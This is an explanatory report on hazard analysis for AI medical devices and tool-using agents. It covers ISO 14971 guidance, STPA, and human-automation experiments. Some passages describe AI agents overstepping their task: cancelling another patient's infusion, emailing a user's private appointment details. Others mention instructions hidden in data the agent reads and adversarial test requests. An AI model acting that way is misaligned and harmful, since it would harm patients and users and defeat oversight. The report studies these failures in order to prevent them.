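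### ISO's guidance on machine learning

In 2023, BSI and its American counterpart AAMI published BS/AAMI 34971, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains that the two bodies meant it to become the basis of international guidance. The international guidance was published on 17 June 2026 as ISO/TS 24971-2, according to Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), an Italian notice that reprints part of the introduction. Like BS/AAMI 34971, the new document leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged, and it adds no requirements.

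NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, singles out an annex in the companion document with 15 rows of hazards, event sequences, harms and possible controls. They cover problems such as poor data, bias and overtrust. Overtrust, a user's excessive faith in the device, is a misinformation hazard. If an assistant places its own orders, no doctor is there to overtrust it, so a manufacturer could remove the doctor's overtrust from its risk analysis as no longer relevant, even while more wrong doses reached patients than before.

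Another annex covers autonomy. NSF describes a scale of six levels, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5, alongside a breakdown of the device's functions. A manufacturer using such a scale has to state how much the device does by itself, but the scale cannot provide the share of errors that a person would have caught, which is needed for the calculation.

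The drafts also assumed human oversight. Both describe devices that generate treatment options, select one and carry it out, possibly without direct user action. The August 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) added "but only with human oversight". By February 2026 the revised draft, which credits AAMI's earlier report, instead called oversight "critical for their safe application". The newer wording is more realistic because it presents oversight as something a manufacturer has to arrange. But "oversight" could mean a doctor approving each dose or a nurse reading the log the next morning, and in the calculation only the doctor's approval prevents any harm.

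ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The summary of the August 2025 draft had no such exclusion. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", since language models are themselves a product of machine learning, and a manufacturer might use one only to sort cases into fixed categories. Such a manufacturer has to decide whether the exclusion applies to its device and defend the decision in its risk file. NSF also finds that the document suits models that have a limited range of outputs and can be tested against known correct answers. The dosing assistant fits that description fairly well even if it runs on a language model, but an agent that can use any program in the hospital does not.

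### Does an open-ended agent have an intended use?

The exclusion applies only to the new guidance, and ISO 14971 itself still covers medical devices that contain language models. (Regulators decide whether a program is a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, distinguishes between advice and devices.) There is a good case that the standard needs no change. ISO reviewed the current edition, ISO (2019), and confirmed it in March 2025. Removing the doctor deletes one event from the chain, and the method accounts for this when the manufacturer recalculates P1.

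The standard already covered machines that act without a clinician's decision. The questions in ISO's guidance for laboratory tests include whether a device passes its results to another that treats the patient immediately, such as a glucose meter connected to an implanted insulin pump. Gorczyca and colleagues describe a related chain of events for an insulin pump with a vibrating alarm, in which the vibration fails, the patient does not notice a problem, too little insulin arrives, and the patient may lose consciousness. Their controls include a flashing light and a sound that starts if the patient does not respond. NSF approves of leaving the process unchanged because manufacturers can use the new guidance without rebuilding their existing systems.

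The objection starts earlier, with the "intended use" on which the whole analysis depends. A manufacturer describes the medical purpose, the patients, the users, the setting and how the device works, then derives the hazards from that description and from foreseeable misuse. The regulators' forum IMDRF (2025) includes a sample statement of intended use in its guidance on software risk. Intended use matters because, as Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, the same technical failure can have different safety implications depending on the intended use and the patient.

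An analyst can derive hazards from a description such as "calculates vancomycin doses for adults on a hospital ward", but not from "helps staff with whatever they ask", which specifies no patients, setting or list of actions. Suppose a doctor asks an agent with wide access to get a patient's antibiotic started quickly, and it cancels another patient's infusion to free a pump. The notion of foreseeable misuse does not help much here, because ISO defines it through "readily predictable human behaviour", and the doctor made an ordinary request. The cancelled infusion is still a hazardous situation under the standard, but the manufacturer had no particular reason to think of it beforehand.

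Car makers have faced a similar problem. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448, a standard for automated driving functions, is based on the assumption that developers can write complete enough specifications before a vehicle goes into service. They argue that a driverless vehicle must also not start a trip outside its design conditions, and must respond safely if conditions change suddenly on the way. The parallel is imperfect because a vehicle can act on the world in only a few ways, while an agent gains new ones with every tool connected to it.

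A manufacturer can answer much of the objection by having the software limit the agent to its intended use. If the dosing agent can do nothing except order two antibiotics on one ward, the hospital has a bounded list of actions to analyse, however the model reasons. The agent could still order a wrong dose, but it could not cancel an infusion. These limits remove the open-endedness that makes such agents attractive. The objection still applies to a product sold on its ability to do anything, because P1 and P2 can only be estimated for hazardous situations that somebody has identified.

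## Control analysis when the model gives the commands

Someone has to think of an event like the cancelled infusion before anyone can estimate its probability, and STPA is largely a procedure for thinking of such events. The analyst lists the commands that one part of a system can give another and works out when each would be dangerous. The list is easy to start for an agent because it acts through tool calls, each of which is a command.

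The method rests on a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson of MIT, in which parts that all work can still cause an accident by interacting badly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the method's handbook, give the example of the car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries moved, the cars disabled themselves, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the cars would probably have missed this, since the device worked exactly as its makers intended. (The 2010 flash crash in American shares was also an interaction of working parts.)

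### The four steps

An analyst works through STPA in this order:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, a leaked secret or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows each controller, the commands it can give (its control actions), the process it commands, and the feedback it gets.
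3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: not giving it is dangerous, giving it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. Write loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might go wrong on its way to the process.

The term "hazard" is narrower in control analysis than in MIL-STD-882E. The weight field that accepts pounds would be a cause, and the hazard would be something like "a patient is about to receive the wrong dose".

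An entry in step three has to include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The assistant orders 770 mg" is incomplete because 770 mg is the right dose for a patient who really weighs 154 kg. "The assistant orders 770 mg for a patient who needs 350 mg" is an unsafe control action, and reversing it gives a constraint the design has to meet. The controller's beliefs belong in step four, where the analyst examines its process model, or its picture of the situation. In this case, the assistant's process model lists the patient's weight as 154 kg.

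Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard would normally catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work. So the 770 mg order is listed whether or not a pharmacist reads it. A team cannot hide the pharmacist's departure by copying an old score, as it could with the 4 in the failure table. But the entry is the same with or without a pharmacist, so it doesn't show how much the pharmacist contributed.

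### Advice as feedback, tool calls as commands

In the advisory version of the dosing assistant, the doctor is the controller because the doctor commands the ordering system, while the assistant supplies information. The unsafe control action is the doctor's order, and the assistant's wrong number enters the analysis at step four as one explanation for that order. In the executing version, the assistant is the controller and its order is the unsafe control action, which is explained by the weight field.

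This changes who has to prevent the overdose. The constraint applies to the doctor in the first analysis and to the software in the second, where an engineer has to build it in. The two controllers also get different feedback. A doctor at the bedside can see that the patient does not weigh 154 kg, whereas the assistant gets the weight only from the field. Removing the doctor therefore removes the only information that could have contradicted the field, and neither a detection score nor P1 would reveal that loss.

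Whether an output is a command or feedback is not always obvious. Leveson and Thomas decide by purpose and authority, not influence. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but does not control it. By that test, an assistant whose advice doctors nearly always follow is still only supplying information. The diagram is the same whether a doctor checks all of that advice or none of it, so an analyst who wants to capture automation bias has to remember to consider it in step four.

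Leveson and Thomas don't treat it as a serious problem if an analyst draws a command as feedback. The analyst will skip it in step three, but step four covers missing and delayed feedback and should turn up the same scenarios. That seems right for finding causes, but the mistake matters more for assigning responsibility. A team that keeps the advisory diagram after the doctor is no longer involved will still list the doctor as the person who prevents the overdose.

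*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI as a controller from AI as a process that people monitor and control. An agent with an approval step is both at once, since it commands its tools and a person commands it. The paper's framework deals with a simple control loop and leaves hybrids of human and AI controllers, and groups of agents, for later work.

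### A calendar agent that sends its own emails

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has three tools: list_events reads all events and their details, update_event changes an event, and send_email sends email to any address.

In one example, a user schedules an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then discloses details of the appointment in its email about the change, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works.

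Two hazards are enough to analyse send_email: somebody learns private details of an event they are not attending, or the people attending an event have different times for it. The table applies the four types to the agent, and then to an advisory version in which the agent only makes suggestions and drafts emails, while the user edits the calendar and presses "send". (The entries are illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

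| Type | Executing: the agent's unsafe command | Advisory: how the agent can cause the same command from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves the meeting and does not email Bob | The agent suggests 3 pm without a draft for Bob, and the user forgets to write |
| Given | The agent tells Bob that the meeting has moved because of an STD treatment appointment | The draft includes the reason, and the user sends it without reading to the end |
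| Wrong time or order | The agent emails Bob the new time, and the calendar update then fails | The agent suggests writing to Bob first, and the user then finds that 3 pm is taken |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Not applicable, since sending an email has no duration | Not applicable |

If the agent emails three of five attendees and stops, the analyst enters the other two emails under "not given". Leveson and Thomas treat other commands without a duration, such as switching a device off, in the same way.

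In every row of the advisory column, two things have to go wrong, and the user has an advantage in catching the second. The user already knows that the appointment is private, while the agent would have to infer this from the event's title alone.

Step four then produces several possible explanations for the disclosure. The model may treat giving a reason as ordinary politeness. The calendar may return the title without marking it as private. Someone may have put misleading instructions into an event that the agent reads. Feedback is also poor, because the mail server can confirm that it sent the message, but the user may not learn what it said until Bob mentions it.

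In this example, the user approved the new time, but the harm came from the wording of the email. An analyst who had drawn one approval step over the whole agent would have missed this. Checking each tool separately would have shown that send_email ran without any approval. The list_events tool also contributed to the harm. It changes nothing in the calendar and looks harmless by itself, but it gives the model the private title that send_email then passes on.

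### From requirements to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues use a shorter method than the table. They list the people affected, including those who only receive invitations, and what each of them values. They turn each value into a loss, look for behaviour that could cause it, and decide which losses are worth preventing. This gives two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details and no private information, unless the user authorises it. The agent must promptly tell the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

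A program cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues rewrite both requirements. Under the first, an event's details are private to the people attending it, and anything derived from those details is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Software can apply this rule without identifying STD treatment as a sensitive subject, because Bob is not on the appointment's list of attendees. Under the second, the model must send one email to each attendee directly after every call to update_event.

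They then sort the agent's possible behaviour into four lists:

- The blocklist holds what the software always refuses, such as passing private data to send_email.
- The mustlist holds what has to happen, such as the emails after an update.
- The allowlist holds what may happen without asking, such as the first email to each attendee after a change.
- Confirmation is for unclear or high-stakes cases, such as including private information because the user may want it there.

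The blocklist is a set of hard blocks, and confirmation is an approval step. Software outside the agent would check each call before it runs, so the rules would hold regardless of the model's reasoning. Doshi and colleagues want to save confirmation for decisions that could cause a real loss, because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

The lists can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking send_email after any use of list_events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so this policy would seem to block the emails that the mustlist requires. Their more flexible alternative is to remove unrelated events from the model's working text before it writes the email. The order rule, as worded, also applies to calls to update_event that fail, so the agent would have to announce a change that never happened. Neither rule stops the agent from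 moving the wrong meeting, a risk that Doshi and colleagues name. A developer would have to add a rule or a confirmation for it.

The idea was checked in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set size, for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With them it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. The check used only a model, with no real agent, calendar or mail server, and the software to intercept real tool calls had not yet been built. The result shows that the policies are sufficient and workable within the model, provided that every piece of data is labelled correctly.

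### Tools added after the analysis

The labels also matter for a more general objection, which is that an agent's list of commands may change. An analyst can go through every command of an aircraft's brakes because that list is fixed. Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes adding a tool easy. Each new tool brings commands that nobody has analysed, and these may be hazardous in combination with existing ones.

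Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool should carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data are confidential, and how far its output can be trusted. Rules can then refer to these labels instead of particular tools. For example, if the blocklist forbids sending confidential data to any tool labelled as writing to the outside world, it will also cover a chat tool added next month.

This answers part of the objection, but the old rules extend to new tools only for hazards the analyst had already considered. A tool that books meeting rooms can spend money, and no rule about privacy or notification would limit the spending. The labels also come from whoever supplies the tool. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools but would need certification or trusted vendors for tools from an open market. They restrict their proposal to agents with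 a specific task, since it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that does everything. Defining intended use under ISO 14971 is difficult for the same reason.

### STPA and FMEA on the same car

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison their method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods such as FMEA had found, and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that the people who had compared STPA with methods like FMEA had either developed STPA or helped its developers. In their own comparison, the difference between the two methods was much smaller.

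They analysed a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes by itself if the driver does not respond. It can therefore change from an advisory system to an executing one within moments. One author had already applied STPA to it in an earlier study, *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*, which described the effort as moderate. A second author then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at those results. The two analyses took about the same time, although nobody measured it precisely.

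STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 as common to both, which leaves 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. In their detailed matching, however, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards and the other 11 STPA hazards have no counterpart. Either way, FMEA found hazards that STPA missed, which contradicts the claim in the handbook.

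STPA and FMEA found much the same types of hazard. FMEA also found many software faults, which some advocates of STPA had said it could not do. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially late or lost messages between components, but only FMEA ranked its findings. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, which is sensible for a team that has the resources to use both.

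Each method was used by only one analyst, so differences in the results could come from either the method or the analyst. The two antibiotic groups both used FMEA, yet had only about a fifth of their failure modes in common. Here, two analysts using different methods both found 11 of the 30 distinct hazards, more than a third. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the car system is simpler than a hospital ward, but they suggest that the choice of analyst may matter at least as much as the choice of method.

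The STPA study's severity ratings treat advice and action very differently. The study rated a missing brake signal as catastrophic but a missing warning to the driver as negligible, on the grounds that the automatic brakes would prevent the crash if everything else worked. The handbook, published later, does not allow analysts to discount an unsafe command because of a safeguard. The discount is understandable, but it makes the warning look unimportant only because the car has automatic brakes, and the rating would be badly wrong for a car without them.

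The authors classed none of the hazards found by either analysis as human error, and they suggest that the system involves little human input. But the driver's response determines whether the car brakes by itself, and the driver can also intervene once braking starts. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence of how well either method finds misinformation hazards.

### Google's use of STPA for outages

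Google has applied STPA to software with no physical parts. Its reliability engineers describe the work in an article for USENIX, a computing association. Their main example is a program that adjusts quotas, which limit how much computing capacity each internal service may use. The program lowers a service's quota if the service consistently uses less than that. This is an executing system, and its most obvious unsafe control action is lowering a quota below what the service needs.

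This happened in 2021, when the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and calculated a new quota to match. As a precaution, the cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could step in, much like the dosing assistant that goes ahead unless the doctor objects. But no one received a message about the cut, and it caused a significant outage when the delay ended.

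The engineers had worked hard on how the program chose a quota and much less on where its usage figures came from. They report that in other systems too, the feedback path is often less well understood than the commands. Someone building an agent can easily make the same mistake by spending far more time on the model's decisions than on the data its tools return.

The engineers report finding and fixing "hundreds of scenarios" across some of Google's most complex systems before they caused outages. Each analysis took weeks of engineering time. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) adds a case in which STPA caught design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. These are the company's accounts of its own successes, with no comparison group, and most of the scenarios might never have caused an outage. The accounts do show that experienced engineers found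 the exercise worth repeating, and Thomas, Klein and Holthaus were still teaching it to others in March 2026 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

Google's experience also supports the complaint that STPA takes a lot of work. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes training that began in 2021 with a class of 40. Participants in a later two-day workshop struggled to draw a useful control structure, mainly because it is hard to choose the right level of detail. A three-day workshop on the whole method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google has since moved to short recordings with homework. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, two of its engineers describe adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

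The usual argument for spending weeks on the analysis is that it costs less than a major outage. This is probably true for Google's core systems and for a hospital's dosing agent, but it is harder to believe for a small company's calendar agent, which may have changed before the analysis is finished.

### Missing probabilities and wrong diagrams

STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength because software and people do not fail at random. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Even without probabilities, an analyst can rank the findings by the losses they lead to.

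The objection still holds, at least for deciding whether to remove a human check. STPA can show that the doctor had a source of feedback that the assistant lacks, but it cannot estimate how many wrong doses the doctor catches. Ranking by loss does not help either, since both designs can lead to the same overdose. However, an inaccurate probability estimate can be worse than none. In the car study, an attacker posing as a sensor got the highest severity rating but scored only 15 out of 125 in the FMEA, because the analyst had put the chance of an attack at 0.01%. Sulaman and colleagues call the score misleading in cases like this. It is reasonable to use STPA to find the unsafe commands and then estimate probabilities for the few that affect the choice of design.

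The other common worry is that the whole analysis depends on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out a tool, its commands won't appear in step three, and step four can't recover them, however carefully it is done. Leveson and Thomas reply that the diagram can start out rough and that later steps expose gaps in it. Holthaus reports that in one Google analysis, a diagram of only four boxes was enough for the team to notice that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Analysts can see such gaps because they expect feedback wherever there is a command, but a missing tool leaves no command in the diagram to check. For an agent, though, a developer can compare the diagram with the list of tools the agent can actually call, which is much easier than any check available for a hospital ward.

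### Language models as analysts

If the main obstacle is tedious work, a language model is an obvious tool to try. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, now a very old model, to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

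One of the 50 listed hazards was that the system recommends trails during hazardous conditions. This is a misinformation hazard, since it leads to harm only if a hiker believes the recommendation and sets out. Another was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing remedy, not a dangerous state. The handbook suggests listing no more than about seven to ten hazards so that the list is easy to review. The model therefore saved people much of the writing but gave them some extra sorting to do. Hong and colleagues leave judgements of relevance to people. They present the example as an illustration for a position paper, and it does not show how many important hazards the model missed.

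Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to keep the model from skipping any of the four types of unsafe control action. In their tool, the model proposes controllers and commands, and ordinary software then creates an empty slot for each type. The model has to fill every slot or explain why it does not apply. When they ran five models on three systems (automatic emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. The slots guarantee coverage only of the controllers and commands that the model proposed, so the analysis still depends on the diagram. One model also returned eight broken answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The log shows what happened, but a hurried reader could easily mistake those entries for judgements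 that the command was safe.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The unsafe control actions include emailing a report with unresolved errors and following instructions that someone has hidden in the system description. From these they derived eight principles for running the tool, in addition to 21 for the analyses it writes. One of the eight is in effect a soft warning, since it stops the tool from exporting a PDF or sending an email until the errors are gone but lets the engineer override this by giving a written reason.

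They tested the tool with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing citations or omitting types of unsafe action. Adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. They also had models analyse the tool's own design. A stronger pair of models arrived at all eight of the running principles and a weaker pair at three. This measurement is shaky because it relied on searching the text for keywords. A longer description of the same tool, with no new components, raised the weaker pair's count from three to eight.

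Most of the tool's output is advice to an engineer, so an unsafe action missing from its report is a misinformation hazard. An engineer who sees a long, tidy table may not look for what it omits. No safety engineers have independently analysed the same systems for comparison, and Tetteh and colleagues call such a comparison the most important validation still to be done. Until then, a list of 183 unsafe actions rather than 45 shows that a model is more thorough, but not that it found the ones that matter.

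## Experiments on people who follow, check or are blocked by machines

STPA gives no estimate of how many wrong doses a doctor would catch, and the 40% in the ISO 14971 example was invented. Experimenters can measure a similar rate by giving people deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Other experiments vary how much of a task the machine does, or test alerts and blocks during the care of real hospital patients.

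### Doctors given wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of what the model had relied on.

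Physician's Weekly reports that the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations should have helped most with the biased model, because they showed that it relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan IHPI, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). But they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, an improvement that Healthcare Dive notes was not statistically significant.

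A biased prediction therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. On these figures, the predictions reduce accuracy overall once more than about one in five is biased. In the experiment half were biased, so clinicians who saw no explanations lost about 4 points on average over the six cases. If one in 20 had been biased, and the clinicians had reacted in the same way, they would have gained about 2 points.

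Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted it and that the group exposed to errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

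In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed cases from real admission records, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better or worse than the first, and seeing the reasoning did not help. They also tended to rate biased answers as neutral or poor, so they apparently noticed a problem but could not correct it. The size of the effect is almost unknown, since the odds ratio of 46 has a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. An unchanged diagnosis also shows only that the advice failed to help, not that it did harm.

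An experiment with radiologists comes closest to measuring *c*, the share of errors that a person catches. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

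| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Wrong grades in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |
| Nobody (suggestions final) | 100% | 0% | 12 |

More experienced readers caught more of the planted errors, but even the very experienced ones missed more than half. More surprisingly, the last column shows that software filing its own grades would have made fewer mistakes than the inexperienced readers who could overrule it, and about as many as the best readers.

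The earlier formula, *e*(1 − *c*), doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people accept every correct output. If they replace a share *r* of correct outputs with wrong ones, the advisory design produces errors in *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r* of cases. A human check then reduces errors only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*r*. For the very experienced readers, *r* was 17.7%. At that rate, if the software had been wrong only 1% of the time, they would have made 18 times as many errors as the software. This extrapolation is a weak argument for removing radiologists, and it may not apply to other tasks. Grading an image is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a doctor who sees a correct dose of 350 mg will rarely change it to a wrong one.

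Still, doctors sometimes fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians must have either rejected correct answers or failed to get them from the model.

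### When the machine chooses the action

These experiments all kept the machine's role fixed. Human-factors researchers have also run experiments that vary it, and in 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of these in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, using the four stages from acquiring information to implementing an action. A condition ranked higher if the machine took over later stages or did more within a stage. They then calculated the correlation between the ranks and the results, which can range from −1 to 1.

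More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). With more automation, people also tended to understand the situation they were supervising less well (−0.29, from 11). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this trade-off is called the lumberjack effect after a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall.

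Six of the experiments compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose actions. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable once they stop choosing actions themselves. This is plausible, but such a strong correlation has little support, because the meta-analysis's table shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch was an author of both.

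The boundary in this finding lies between analysis and recommendation, rather than between advice and execution. The dosing assistant chooses a dose even in the advisory design, so if the finding is right, the doctor's grasp of the case suffers as soon as the assistant starts recommending doses, before it places any orders. To keep the doctor alert, the assistant would have to stop at the analysis, for example by showing how fast the patient's kidneys clear the drug, and leave the dose to the doctor. The breakdowns also involved machines that stopped working, so they tested whether people could take over, which is a different skill from noticing that 770 mg is too much.

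Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled professionals. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Most of the correlations in the four experiments were zero.

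Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different degrees of automation, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. Their workload did not change measurably, and neither did their performance when something failed.

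Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve did not close, but the computerised procedures meant to help the crew kept working, and a working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. The test of awareness covered which readings mattered, not their current values. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

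The reply is convincing about the valve, because an experiment in which the aid never fails can't show how professionals cope when it does. But it doesn't provide the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces. A hospital has good reason to test its own staff for the effect, but no grounds for including a numerical estimate of it in a risk file.

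A later experiment in simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), suggests that giving people a lower and a higher degree of automation together could help them notice when only the higher one fails, but could make things worse when both fail. If the dosing assistant shows the patient's weight beside its recommendation, a doctor can catch a mistake in the multiplication, but if that weight is wrongly shown as 154 kg, a dose of 770 mg will look right.

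The older findings may also not apply to language models. Clemson University's catlab (2026) points out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that the classical experiments used trained operators on bounded tasks, whereas generative AI covers all four stages at once for untrained users on any subject. However, the lab defines the fourth stage as specifying an action, so chatbots that only write out instructions count. It is unknown whether the effects would be stronger or weaker for untrained users.

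### A block that delayed treatment

A hard block works even when people are inattentive, but it also stops orders that a patient needs. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises a trial that Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely.

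The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Pennsylvania hospitals to a new alert or to existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk. The alert blocked the order and instructed the clinician either to stop the other drug or to call the pharmacy. Strom and Schinnar call it a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could bypass it without a call by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They did so for only seven alerts.

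A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave this response to 57% of the 194 alerts. In the other group, they did so after 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The ten-minute limit may make the block look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist could easily take longer than that to phone the clinician.

Four patients in the alert group then went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The ethics board had the trial stopped early. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

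The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. In ISO 14971 terms, the delays were four hazardous situations with no identified harm. Four is still a lot, since the alert appeared for only 52 patients in the group. But the researchers had not counted how many patients bled after getting both drugs, so nobody knows whether the block prevented more harm than it risked. The trial shows that a block needs a quick bypass for urgent cases, and that somebody has to look for the patients it delays.

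### Accurate alerts followed by more deaths

An alert that only informs looks much safer than one that blocks an action. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of an informational alert in 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Ethics boards allowed the trial to proceed without asking patients for consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. For about half of the patients, a pop-up appeared when anyone authorized to write orders opened their record. It offered to add the diagnosis to the record and linked to a list of low-risk tests, but did not recommend a treatment for the individual patient.

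Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Among the 765 patients in the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of those with the alert died (59 patients), compared with 8.6% of those without it (33 patients). The four teaching hospitals had slightly fewer deaths with the alert, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

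Wilson and colleagues looked for the cause of the deaths but did not find it. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids more often, but the fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts. The researchers suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important care or pressured them to do something unnecessary. Large teaching hospitals may also have systems that catch the resulting mistakes.

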